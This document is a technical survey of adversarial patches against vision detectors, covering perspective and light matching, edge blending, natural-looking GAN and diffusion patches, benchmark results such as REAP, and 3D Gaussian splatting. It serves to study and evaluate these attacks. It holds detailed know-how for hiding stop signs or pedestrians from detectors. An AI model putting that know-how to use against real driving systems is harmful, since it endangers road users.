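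Suppose a square sign, one unit on each side, appears with its left edge 100 pixels tall, its right edge 50 pixels tall and 60 pixels between them. Its corners $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ appear at $(0,0)$, $(0,100)$, $(60,25)$ and $(60,75)$. The solution is

$$X=\frac{120u}{u+1},\qquad Y=\frac{50u+100v}{u+1}$$

The centre of the sign appears at $X=40$ because the far half looks narrower than the near half. An affine transformation, which can stretch and slant a picture but keeps parallel lines parallel, would put the centre at $X=30$. It has only six unknowns, so three points are enough to determine it.

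To draw the patch, a program usually uses the inverse of the homography to find the point on the patch that matches each pixel of the photograph. That point rarely falls exactly on one patch pixel, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. It warps the mask in the same way. If a branch hangs in front of the sign, the program must also set the mask to 0 wherever the branch is, or the patch will appear to be in front of the branch. This requires a map of which pixels belong to which object, drawn by a person or estimated by a model.

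Bagley, Meakin and colleagues explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) that rescaling a patch, or viewing it from farther away, mixes neighbouring colours and smooths away fine detail. This can weaken an attack, so they group the patch's pixels into larger areas of one colour during optimisation, which makes the pattern depend less on that detail. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), blurring a patch slightly, with a filter three pixels wide, significantly reduced its success rate, but adding the same amount to every colour value made almost no difference.

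### Matching brightness and contrast

The simplest way to match light is to multiply every pixel value in the patch by one number and add another:

$$y=\alpha x+\beta$$

In this equation, $x$ is a value in the original patch and $y$ is the value in the finished picture, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The number $\alpha$ changes the contrast and $\beta$ shifts the brightness.

Take a patch with values from 0.1 to 0.9 and a shaded sign that spans 0.10 to 0.45. Matching the darkest values to each other and the brightest values to each other gives $\alpha=0.35/0.8=0.4375$ and $\beta=0.10-0.4375\times0.1=0.05625$, so

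$$y=0.4375x+0.05625$$

The patch's contrast falls from 0.8 to 0.35, about 44% of its original value. The differences between neighbouring pixels, which the attack depends on, shrink in the same proportion.

A single pair of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cannot reproduce every effect of the lighting and camera. Under an orange street lamp, blue values fall more than red ones, so each colour would need its own pair. A shadow may fall across only half of the sign. A glossy surface has highlights that depend on the camera's position, and blur mixes neighbouring pixels. Sensor noise varies from pixel to pixel, and a patch without noise looks too clean in a grainy night photograph.

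Researchers have modelled some of these effects separately. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) presents 105,500 computer-generated pictures of German road signs. Its renderer calculates the light in the scene, then adds exposure and white-balance errors, lens flare and noise. *Adversarial Image Composition with Auxiliary Illumination* (2020), which is about realistic compositing rather than attacks, describes a network that also generates a shadow for the inserted object. A reconstructed 3D scene can provide information about light and shadow that a single photograph lacks.

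The printer and camera also change the colours of a printed patch. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks robot-control models, models this change with a small network trained on a photograph of a printed board of reference colours. The network converts each digital colour to its photographed counterpart before the homography is applied. This calibration covers the printer, camera and room light together, but would presumably need repeating in a different room.

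### REAP: patches on real road signs

Hingun and colleagues built REAP to match patches to the perspective and light of real signs on a large scale. An earlier collection, APRICOT, has about 1,000 photographs of printed patches, but researchers can't replace those patches with new ones. REAP adds the patch digitally, so researchers can test any pattern on the same signs.

The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a set of 20,000 street scenes whose annotators outlined the traffic signs but did not record their types. Hingun and colleagues trained a classifier on another dataset to label the types, then corrected its labels. The benchmark's 14,651 signs appear in 8,433 of the photographs. The main version of the benchmark has 100 common sign types, and a simpler version, REAP-S, has 11 groups based on shape and size.

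These groups make it possible to state patch sizes in inches, but a photograph does not show a sign's actual size. A US stop sign may be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide. Hingun and colleagues assigned each group one standard size, taken from the US guidelines for expressways. If a sign is smaller than the assigned size, the benchmark draws a 10-inch patch too small.

To find the perspective, Hingun and colleagues' program traces the sign's outline and takes its convex hull, the tightest surrounding shape with no dents. This fills notches left by annotation errors or by objects in front of the sign. The program then tries to fit an ellipse and, if the fit is poor, a polygon. If the shape doesn't match the type of sign, the program flags the sign for a person to inspect. It uses four corners of the polygon, or the ends of the ellipse's two axes, as the matched points. Triangles have only three corners,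 so the program uses an affine transformation for them. The researchers checked all the annotations by eye and fixed the errors.

To match the light, they set $\beta$ to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and $\alpha$ to the difference between the 20th and 80th percentiles. A few very bright or dark pixels therefore have little influence. Black in the patch takes the 20th-percentile value and white takes the 80th. If those values were 0.10 and 0.45, a patch with values from 0.1 to 0.9 would end up between 0.135 and 0.415, a contrast of 0.28, which is even less than in the worked example.

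Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a real patch, then drew the patch digitally onto the pictures that lacked one and compared the results with the photographs of the real patch. The average error in the position of the patch's corners was 1.13 with a homography, 1.35 with an affine transformation and 1.72 when they only moved and scaled the patch. For light, the average error in pixel values was 0.110 with the percentile method, 0.113 with a fitted polynomial and 0.117 when they matched the mean and spread of the colours. These errors varied by about 0.035 between samples, so the three methods performed about equally well.

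An error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 28 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, which is far from an exact match. Hingun and colleagues chose the percentile by trying several on these same 44 pairs, so the error would probably be a little higher on new signs. The test covers corner positions and pixel values, but not whether a detector responds to a drawn patch as it does to a real one.

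### What the attacks and the defence achieved

Hingun and colleagues attacked three detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO) with full access to each model. They optimised one patch for each type of sign on five photographs, or 50 for REAP-S, and tested it on the other photographs. They also tested adversarially trained versions of the detectors. For comparison, they ran a simpler simulation, similar to those common in earlier work, that pasted a standard drawing of each sign at a random place on a photograph and rotated it by up to 15 degrees.

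These are the average attack success rates on REAP-S and in the simulation. The small patch is 10 by 10 inches, and the large one consists of two patches of 10 by 20 inches.

| Detector | Small patch, simulation | Small patch, REAP-S | Large patch, simulation | Large patch, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
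| Hardened Faster R-CNN | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| Hardened YOLOF | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| Hardened DINO | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simulation predicted success on real signs poorly. For the ordinary detectors, it overestimated the attack's success rate by 13 to 18 percentage points with the large patch and by 29 to 50 points with the small one. It was especially misleading about the defence. In the simulation, the hardened YOLOF looked as vulnerable as the ordinary Faster R-CNN, but on REAP-S the attack succeeded about a third as often. The simulation alone could have suggested that adversarial training did little for YOLOF.

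Light matching lowered the success rates against YOLOF and Faster R-CNN, but it accounts for less than half of the small-patch gap in each case, so other differences must matter too. For example, each real sign has its own wear, size and surroundings, while the simulation used one clean drawing per type. Light still mattered more than perspective. Loss of contrast is a plausible reason, since a uniform change in brightness has very little effect on a patch.

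Hingun and colleagues conclude that even a clearly visible patch succeeds on fewer than 28% of signs when the model has no defence, but this was true only of the small patch against DINO. The small patch succeeded about 39% of the time against the other two detectors, and the large patch succeeded more than 80% of the time against all three. The benchmark supports only the narrower conclusion that patches small enough to have some chance of going unnoticed usually fail.

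On the version with 100 sign types, the small patch raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points for the ordinary detectors, but by less than two for the hardened Faster R-CNN and YOLOF. The hardened DINO missed fewer signs with the patch (1.8%) than without it (9.4%). Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to patches during training, in which case it may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign.

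Hingun and colleagues found these results surprising enough to try stronger attacks. Optimising a separate patch for every sign raised the small patch's success rate to 16.0% against the hardened Faster R-CNN, 28.2% against the hardened YOLOF and 2.7% against the hardened DINO. Random changes of colour and added noise during optimisation made no clear difference. They acknowledge that an attacker with more than 50 photographs might do better.

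Some later researchers have built their own test sets instead of using REAP. *AdvScene* counts REAP as important evidence that patches can affect real systems, but it objects that such datasets consist of separate images, so it reconstructs whole scenes. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) introduces another dataset, for comparing defences.

Researchers also still run very small physical tests, which REAP was partly meant to replace. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attached two printed bars to a speed-limit sign, photographed it from four distances and tested four classifiers on the photographs. Its defence raised the number of correct classifications from 6 to 12 out of 16, but all 16 depend on the same four photographs.

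### Real light and digital light

REAP's realism test compared pictures. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) instead compared how an attack responds to real changes in a scene and to digital imitations of those changes. Their indoor scene had a few ordinary objects, including a cup, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. They printed a patch designed to stop the detector YOLOv3 from finding any of the objects, and changed the light with a coloured lamp. They then inserted the patch digitally and made the corresponding changes in software.

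They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. A lower mAP meant the patch worked better.

In one matched pair of scenes under coloured light, the mAP was 0.40 with the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the digital test made the patch look much more effective than it was. The printed patch failed when the lamp's hue was between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly blue to purple. The digital patch weakened only slightly, at hues between 150 and 200 degrees.

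The digital scene in that pair was the best match Schack and colleagues could produce. They trained a small network to find the changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that would make a picture taken in normal light look as if it were lit by the lamp. The network needed all four changes to imitate a single lamp, and the pictures still did not match. Schack and colleagues take this as a sign that colour changes alone cannot reproduce coloured light. That is plausible, because a lamp lights near and far objects differently and each material reflects its light differently. But the network learned from only 23 images, so a better network might have come closer.

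Brightness also affected the printed and digital patches differently. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and gradually brightened the room. The printed patch stopped working once the picture was overexposed, because the brightest pixels had all reached the maximum value, which erased part of the pattern. The digital patch worked about equally well at every brightness.

A second printed patch, which attacked the detector YOLOv5 and had to overlap its target, mostly worked better in bright light. As the light increased from 4 to 61 lux, the detector's confidence score for a person fell from 0.63 to 0.01. For the tennis racket, the patch worked worse in bright light, and the score rose from 0 at 6 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. Because the direction of the effect depends on the patch and the object, no single correction for brightness would make digital tests accurate.

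Changes of angle and size were much easier to imitate. The printed and digital versions of the first patch both still worked when tilted by up to 40 degrees, and both failed when rotated more than 20 degrees in their own plane. Larger patches worked better in both settings, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. The effect of the overlapping patch could change abruptly with size, and confidence in the tennis racket fell from 0.86 with a patch 7 cm wide to 0.09 with one 11 cm wide. Schack and colleagues used a patch of random noise as a control, and discarded sizes at which simply covering the object could explain the result.

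### Softening the edge

Even with the right perspective and light, a patch can look pasted in if its edge is too sharp. Feathering, a form of alpha blending, replaces the ones and zeros near the edge of the mask with values in between. Where the mask is 0.5, the finished pixel is half patch and half background.

A feather inside the patch fades the pattern near the edges. A 6-pixel feather inside each edge of a 60-pixel patch leaves a 48-by-48-pixel centre untouched, or 64% of the area. The same feather leaves only 36% of a 30-pixel patch untouched, so although smaller patches are easier to hide, they lose a larger share of their pattern to a feather of the same width.

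Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, put the feather outside the edge. Their program removes pedestrians from the video of a fixed roadside camera by covering each one with the same area from an earlier frame. The mask is 1 over the whole inserted rectangle. At a distance $d$ outside the rectangle, its value is

$$A(d)=\phi\big(1-\min(1,\,d/w)\big),\qquad \phi(t)=t^2(3-2t)$$

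The mask falls smoothly from 1 at the edge to 0 at distance $w$, the feather width. The program tries several widths for each pedestrian and keeps the one with the lowest seam loss, which is the average difference between narrow strips of pixels on either side of the edge.

An outside feather blends inserted pixels with the background beyond the insert's edge, but the equations don't specify where those inserted pixels come from. An earlier video frame has them, because the scene continues past the rectangle. An adversarial patch has no pixels past its edge, so a program would have to extend the pattern and make the patch slightly larger.

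Hasan and colleagues tested the method on 191 frames. At a resolution of 1280 by 720 pixels, the detector YOLO26 missed every pedestrian in 94.48% of the attacked frames, whether the seam loss used absolute or squared differences. But they did not compare the blended seam with a hard edge, and their attack removes the pedestrian, so there is no delicate pattern for blending to damage. Their success rate therefore does not show that an adversarial patch would still work after feathering.

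Another option is to make the whole patch partly transparent. *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (2023) found that more opaque patches were more effective but easier to see. Soft-light blending, which lightens or darkens the background according to the patch, looked the most natural in the researchers' own visual judgement. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) optimises the opacity of each pixel together with the pattern, so the patch doesn't need to be equally visible everywhere.

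*Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023) instead describes a network that refines a patch generated by another network. The second network is trained to preserve the attack while avoiding a visible boundary, with a penalty based on the variance of the pixels inside and outside the edge.

### Gradient-domain blending and harmonisation

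Gradient-domain blending, also called Poisson blending, tries to keep the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixel values themselves. If $p$ is the patch and $f$ the blended result, the program minimises

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\big[(f_i-f_j)-(p_i-p_j)\big]^2$$

over all pairs of neighbouring pixels $i$ and $j$, with $f$ fixed to the background's values along the border. The result is the patch plus a correction that removes the mismatch at the border and changes smoothly across the interior. For instance, if the background is 0.4 darker than the patch at the left end of a single row of pixels and 0.2 darker at the right end, the program darkens the middle by 0.3.

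Poisson blending should damage an adversarial pattern less than feathering does, because it preserves fine texture and mainly shifts brightness and colour. This is a prediction from the mathematics, not a measured result. However, Poisson blending does not reduce contrast. On the shaded sign from the earlier example, the patch would keep its full contrast of 0.8, more than twice the sign's. If its values were centred on the middle of the sign's range, they would run from −0.125 to 0.675, and the program would have to clip every value below 0.

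Learned image harmonisation uses a neural network to make the inserted object match the rest of the picture. The network in *Deep Image Harmonization* (2017) takes the composite and its mask, and uses the content of the scene as well as its colours. In pairwise comparisons, it was the only method tested that clearly improved on plain cut-and-paste. It processes the image in a single pass, whereas earlier methods usually needed more than ten seconds for a 512 by 512 pixel image.

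Some newer relighting models alter objects as well as light. In tests on driving scenes, *WarpI2I* (2026) found that IC-Light turned green traffic arrows into round lights or removed them, and that DreamLight turned green arrows red or yellow. Such changes could easily destroy a fine adversarial pattern. They could also spoil a test image by changing the correct answer.

*Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a harmonisation network to the optimisation of adversarial patches against aerial object detectors. Each time the program pastes the current patch onto a photograph, the network adjusts the patch to the light and colour of the background, so the optimiser works on something closer to what a camera would record. Chen and colleagues tested the patches against four detectors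 in six simulated 3D scenes and report that the method was effective.

Harmonisation was meant to make patches work better in the physical world, not to make them harder to notice. In the tests, the 3D renderer supplied the light, so harmonisation affected only how the program designed the pattern. The tests therefore don't show how much harmonising a finished patch to fit a photograph would weaken its effect. Measuring that would require testing the same patch in the same photographs with and without harmonisation, and having people rate both versions.

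## Making the object look like something that belongs there

A garish pattern stands out even when its perspective and lighting match the scene. To make it look ordinary, researchers constrain the pattern during optimisation so that it stays close to a photograph, a drawing or a logo. This constraint should weaken the attack, but it does not always do so in published comparisons.

### Small changes to a real picture

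The simplest constraint is to start with a real picture and let each pixel change only slightly. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, did this for image classifiers, aiming for patches that people would take for scrawls or logos. If $r$ is the real picture and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, their method, VRAP, looks for

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{|p-r|\leq\epsilon}\left[\min_{i,j,\lambda,\gamma}J\big(x\oplus_{i,j}\lambda p^{\gamma},\,y\big)-L_{tv}(p)\right]$$

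Here $x\oplus_{i,j}p$ is the photograph with the patch at row $i$, column $j$, and $J$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ imitate the way a printer shifts colours, and $L_{tv}$ is the smoothness penalty. At each step, the program moves the patch to the nearby position where the attack is weakest and then adjusts the pixels to make it stronger there. (The paper has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward rough patterns, so a minus sign was presumably intended.)

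Wang and Wang tested VRAP on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, with full access to each model. With $\epsilon=16$ and a patch size of 0.3 (probably the patch's width as a fraction of the photograph's, which would make it 9% of the area), the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on all four classifiers and every time on VGG-16. They counted only photographs that the classifier still labelled correctly with the unaltered picture $r$ in the same place, so covering part of the scene cannot explain the errors by itself.

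VRAP optimises a separate patch for each photograph. In the physical test, Wang and Wang printed patches for a water bottle, a roll of toilet paper and a computer mouse. All three fooled the classifier, which classified the unaltered pictures correctly. They do not report a success rate over many photographs or angles.

### Searching among generated pictures

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that learn together. A generator turns lists of random numbers, called latent vectors, into pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones. After training, the generator can turn a typical latent vector into a plausible picture. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) searched for a latent vector whose picture would hide a person from a detector. Later papers call the method NatPatch.

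The program starts with a random latent vector $z$, generates the patch $G(z)$, pastes it onto people's clothes in training photographs and runs the detector. It then changes $z$, and leaves the generator as it is, to reduce

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\left[D^{\,j}_{obj}(x'_i)\,D^{\,j}_{person}(x'_i)\right]+0.1\,L_{tv}\big(G(z)\big)$$

For each candidate box $j$ in the patched photograph $x'_i$, the program multiplies the objectness score by the probability that the object is a person, and it keeps the highest product. It also clips every number in the latent vector $z$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, because vectors far from zero tend to give unrealistic pictures. The default $\tau$ is 50, which is very loose for a generator trained on numbers that mostly fall between −3 and 3, so most of the realism must come from the generator itself.

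Hu, Kung and colleagues used a generator that makes pictures of dogs in their main experiments. They also printed a 40 by 30 cm patch on a T-shirt. The detector found the wearer in 24% to 38% of cases indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors, while it always found a second person in an ordinary shirt. Wang and Wang object that a patch covering nearly half a T-shirt may be too large for practical use.

Other researchers have varied the generator or the search. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* describes an attack called TnT, whose generator was trained on flowers and makes flower-like patches. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) uses an evolution strategy instead of the detector's gradients. The strategy tries many latent vectors and moves towards the ones that work best, so the attacker doesn't need access to the detector's internals. But a generator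 can only produce the kinds of things it was trained on, and *AdvART* (2023) adds that the search may not end at a natural-looking patch.

Diffusion models offer a wider choice of subjects. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate a first patch from a text prompt, such as one asking for a photograph of a Pomeranian. At each step of the optimisation, their program adds noise to the patch $p$, about halfway to pure noise, and removes it again in three steps with the same prompt $c$. It pastes the cleaned patch $p'$ onto people and updates $p$ to reduce

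$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_{det}(x_i,p')+0.1\,L_{tv}(p'),\qquad p'=\mathrm{Denoise}\big(\mathrm{Noise}(p),\,c\big)$$

$L_{det}$ is the same detection score as in NatPatch. Repeated denoising pulls the patch back towards a picture that matches the prompt. With too little noise, the pictures looked much like NatPatch's, and with too much, the program could no longer steer them towards a successful attack.

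The table gives the detectors' mean average precision (mAP) for people wearing each patch, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Both papers treated the detector's output on clean photographs as correct, so the score without a patch is 100%. Thys and colleagues' patch, which has no naturalness constraint, was optimised only against YOLOv2. The NatPatch and diffusion patches were optimised against the detector in each row.

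| Detector | Grey square | Unconstrained patch | NatPatch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66% | 2.13% | 12.06% | 11.62% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17% | 22.51% | 34.93% | 28.53% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52% | 8.74% | 10.02% | 8.31% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52% | 12.89% | 22.63% | 14.47% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74% | 3.25% | 8.67% | 8.45% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54% | 39.41% | 42.47% | 37.81% |

The unconstrained patch beat NatPatch on every detector, including five it had not been optimised against. The diffusion patches were stronger than NatPatch in every row, but they did not transfer as well. Lin and colleagues say their patches attack better than NatPatch across models, but their best patch from a single detector averaged 38.35% over nine detectors, against 36.99% for NatPatch, where lower means a stronger attack. Only a patch optimised against all the detectors together beat NatPatch's average,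 at 32.35%. The unconstrained patch averaged 19.86%.

### Looking natural and suiting the scene

A picture of a dog looks natural on a T-shirt but would look very strange on a stop sign, however good the picture. VRAP, NatPatch and the diffusion method all make a patch look natural by itself, but none of their losses measures whether it suits its surroundings. MAGIC's language-model judge checks part of this, but only after the program has generated the picture.

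Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe their method as a context-aware GAN. Its generator takes a seed patch $s$ and turns it into an adversarial patch $G(s)$, with the loss

$$L=-\log P\big(y_t\mid x\oplus G(s)\big)+\lambda_1\lVert G(s)-s\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert\phi(G(s))-\phi(s)\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards the attacker's chosen label $y_t$. The second keeps the patch's pixels close to the seed's, and the third does the same for its features $\phi$, which another neural network computes. There is no discriminator, so this isn't a GAN in the usual sense. The generator doesn't receive the scene, which affects only where the patch is placed. The program chooses that position with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions a classifier relies on for a given label. A patch that stays close to its seed can therefore look as out of place in the photograph as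 the seed did.

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates "consistently exceeding 99%". Most of the results above 99% come from using Grad-CAM to place 64-by-64-pixel patches on 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs. These patches cover about 8% of the picture, and their success rates on six classifiers ranged from 99.59% to 99.99%. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, which cover 2% of the picture, the success rate exceeded 99% on only two of the six classifiers and fell as low as 33.39%. When the larger patches were placed at random, success rates ranged from 8.73% to 87.91%. On German traffic signs, no result reached 99%. Kazoom and colleagues did not print any patches and left physical tests to future work.

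Two tables also give different figures, 79.89% and 99.89%, for a patch in the centre of the picture with what appears to be the same classifier, patch size and loss. Kazoom and colleagues define success in one place as the classifier giving the attacker's chosen label and in another as any wrong label. They also call the attack black-box, but their generator learns by following the gradient of the target model's output, and they don't explain how an attacker without access to the model would get that gradient. The results support little more than a strong digital attack with a fairly large patch in a carefully chosen position.

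A generator that does receive the scene is the subject of *DynamicPAE* by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024). Its inputs are the part of the image around the patch, the whole image, the patch's location and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The main part of its loss is

$$L=\lambda L_{atk}+(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\big[\mathrm{MSE}(x,x')+\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')\big]$$

$L_{atk}$ is the detector's highest confidence among the boxes that overlap the person. The bracket measures how much the patched image $x'$ differs from the original $x$, pixel by pixel (MSE) and in the features of a neural network (LPIPS). The program adjusts $\alpha$ during training to balance attack strength against similarity to the original. After training, a user can set $\lambda$ for each patch. When $\lambda$ is 0, the generator tries to reproduce what the patch covers, such as the person's shirt. When $\lambda$ is 1, it uses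 information about the scene only to strengthen the attack, so a patch can depend on its scene without blending into it.

With $\lambda=0.8$, average precision fell by a mean of 58.8 percentage points across six detectors and two datasets, about twice as much as with the fixed patches used for comparison. Generating a patch took about 11 milliseconds on a laptop. The physical prototype connected the generator to a camera and a display, because a printed patch could not change with the scene. The display makes concealment harder in another way, since a lit screen on a person's chest looks odd.

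Hu, Liu and colleagues measured stealth by comparing the whole image before and after the attack. One of their measures was structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Against YOLOv8 on the COCO dataset, their patches scored 0.991 and patches of random noise scored 0.989. Both kinds of patch leave nearly all of the image unchanged, so the measure hardly separates a discreet patch from an obvious one.

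### Why a natural patch should be weaker

Let $A$ be the set of all patches of a given size, $N$ the natural-looking ones, and $J(p)$ the average loss that the attacker wants to reduce, over fixed photographs and simulated conditions. Then

$$\min_{p\in N}J(p)\;\geq\;\min_{p\in A}J(p)$$

The best natural patch is also in $A$, so the best patch in $A$ must be at least as good. This holds for any definition of "natural" and any model. We can't infer from this how much the constraint weakens the patch, and it wouldn't weaken it at all if the best patch in $A$ happened to look natural.

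Hu, Kung and colleagues give a reason to expect that making a patch look natural will make it less effective. Detectors learn from huge numbers of ordinary photographs, so they have learned to ignore most of the variation in such pictures. The more a patch looks like an ordinary picture, the less likely it is to trigger an unusual response.

The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the strength of the constraint. With DynamicPAE, YOLOv5's average precision was 78.2% at $\lambda=0$, almost the same as with no patch (79.0%), and fell to 43.8% at $\lambda=0.5$ and 14.9% at $\lambda=1$. Loosening the limit $\tau$ made NatPatch's patches less natural and its attack stronger, and VRAP generally succeeded more often with a larger $\epsilon$. All three tests used the model that the patch had been optimised against.

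The argument also assumes that the optimiser finds the best patch in each set. Often it doesn't, and a smaller set can be easier to search. Hu, Liu and colleagues compared their generator with projected gradient descent (PGD), which here optimises the patch's pixels directly for each image. With no random changes of position, angle or size, 512 steps of PGD reduced YOLOv5's average precision to 1.7%, while the generator reduced it to 13.7%. With random changes, even 2,048 steps of PGD only reduced it to 27.0%, while the generator reduced it to 16.3%. PGD could have produced any patch that the generator made, so it must have missed better patches. Hu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the random changes, which make the gradient noisy, and they accept that PGD might beat the generator if it ran for long enough.

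A realism term can even help the optimiser. When Hu, Liu and colleagues trained their DynamicPAE generator without the task of reproducing the original image, it produced nearly the same patch for every scene. Adding that task lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 65.63% to 26.33%, although they tested both versions at $\lambda=1$, where realism no longer counts. Similarly, Kazoom and colleagues' attack succeeded about 75% of the time with the attack term alone and more than 97% of the time with all three terms. A perfect optimiser should have reached the lowest attack loss with the attack term alone. Kazoom and colleagues' paper has other inconsistencies, so the DynamicPAE result is better evidence.

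NatPatch has the same difficulty inside its own restricted set. Optimising a patch under random shifts of position, which should make it better at withstanding them, didn't help. The detector's mAP was 31.63% with that patch and 30.15% with one optimised without the shifts. Hu, Kung and colleagues suggest that the latent space is too small to contain a patch that withstands every change. That could explain why both patches were weak, but not why the extra training didn't help, since both came from the same latent space. The difference is small, and the patches were tested on different photographs from those used in training, so chance may also have played a part.

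The inequality also does not apply to models that were not part of $J$, or to conditions that the simulation left out. An unconstrained patch may exploit a quirk of one detector, while a natural patch may have to rely on features that many detectors share. This is plausible but unproven. In one flat simulation, NatPatch and an unconstrained method called T-SEA had similar success rates, 29.51% and 30.34%. In a 3D simulation with another dataset, Hu, Liu and colleagues measured 14.94% for NatPatch and 64.07% for T-SEA. The change in conditions favoured the unconstrained patch here, but the argument does not rule out the reverse.

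Finally, a generator that makes a new patch for each scene has more options than an attacker who must use one patch everywhere, so DynamicPAE's advantage over fixed patches is not evidence against the argument.

### AdvPatch and NatPatch on the same scenes

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPatch*, compared their own attack with older ones on pedestrians inserted into reconstructed driving scenes. The older attacks include NatPatch and AdvPatch, their name for Thys and colleagues' unconstrained method. These are the attack success rates:

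| Test | AdvPatch | NatPatch |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, average of nine tests | 23.45% | 19.37% |
| Optimised on YOLOv5, tested on YOLOv8 | 35.97% | 47.30% |
| Optimised on YOLOv5, average of 15 unseen models | 28.29% | 34.80% |
| Five kinds of pedestrian motion, average | 39.56% | 52.36% |

The white-box tests covered three detectors on three datasets. AdvPatch won seven of the nine tests, as expected from the constraint argument. NatPatch won on 11 of the 15 unseen models. AdvPatch won on the other four, which were YOLO26, SSD, Cascade R-CNN and VisionReasoner, the last by less than a tenth of a point. On their face, these results suggest that the natural patch is somewhat weaker against the known model but somewhat stronger against others.

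However, AdvPatch and NatPatch differ in much more than naturalness. AdvPatch changes pixels, while NatPatch changes a latent vector. AdvPatch's loss also includes a penalty for unprintable colours, which NatPatch's doesn't, and the two were designed with different random transformations. Any of these differences could affect how well a patch transfers. The diffusion patch from *Diffusion to Confusion* shows how much the method matters. Like NatPatch, it has a naturalness constraint, but it beat AdvPatch in all nine white-box tests, averaging 37.83%.

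The transfer results are also hard to reconcile with the white-box ones. NatPatch succeeded against Faster R-CNN 17.45% of the time on the Waymo dataset when optimised for that detector, but 39.01% in the transfer test, when optimised for YOLOv5. A patch would normally do better against the detector it was made for. The transfer table has no dataset label, so its scenes may have been easier. But MotionPatch's transfer figures for Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR match its white-box figures on Waymo to two decimal places, which suggests that the tables share data or contain an error. Wang and colleagues explain neither NatPatch's higher transfer rate nor the matching figures.

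In the earlier papers, the pattern on unseen detectors was reversed, and the unconstrained patch did much better than NatPatch. Those comparisons used ordinary photographs of people and patches optimised on different source detectors, so they don't isolate the effect of naturalness either. A fair test would keep the optimiser, source detector and transformations the same, vary only $\epsilon$, $\tau$ or $\lambda$, and measure success on detectors not used in the optimisation.

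## Inserting the object into a reconstructed 3D scene

To avoid the errors of a flat overlay, some researchers now rebuild all or part of the scene in three dimensions and render the object as a camera would see it. A pattern on someone's clothes, for example, is rarely flat or fully visible. A homography can't wrap it around the chest or follow the creases at the elbow. A single brightness setting can't match a street lamp that lights one shoulder and leaves the other dark. If a parked car hides the person's legs, the mask doesn't record that the car is closer to the camera.

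### How Gaussian splatting works

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) starts with photographs of a static scene taken from many positions. Standard software matches details across the photographs to work out where each camera was, which also produces a sparse cloud of 3D points. The program places a Gaussian, a small blurred ellipsoid, at each point. Each Gaussian has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing direction.

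To render a picture, the program projects the Gaussians onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th Gaussian, counting from the front, and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of the $i$-th Gaussian's light that passes through the Gaussians in front of it.

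The program compares each rendered picture with the real photograph taken from the same position and adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference. Where detail is missing, it copies small Gaussians and splits large ones, and it deletes those that have become almost transparent. The real scenes that Kerbl and colleagues reconstructed contained one to five million Gaussians. Full training took 27 to 42 minutes on average, depending on the dataset, and the finished scenes rendered at more than 130 pictures per second. The earlier method with the best image quality needed 48 hours of training and about ten seconds per picture. At these speeds, an attack that renders 160,000 pictures during optimisation would spend about 20 minutes rendering with Gaussians, compared with 18 days using the earlier method.

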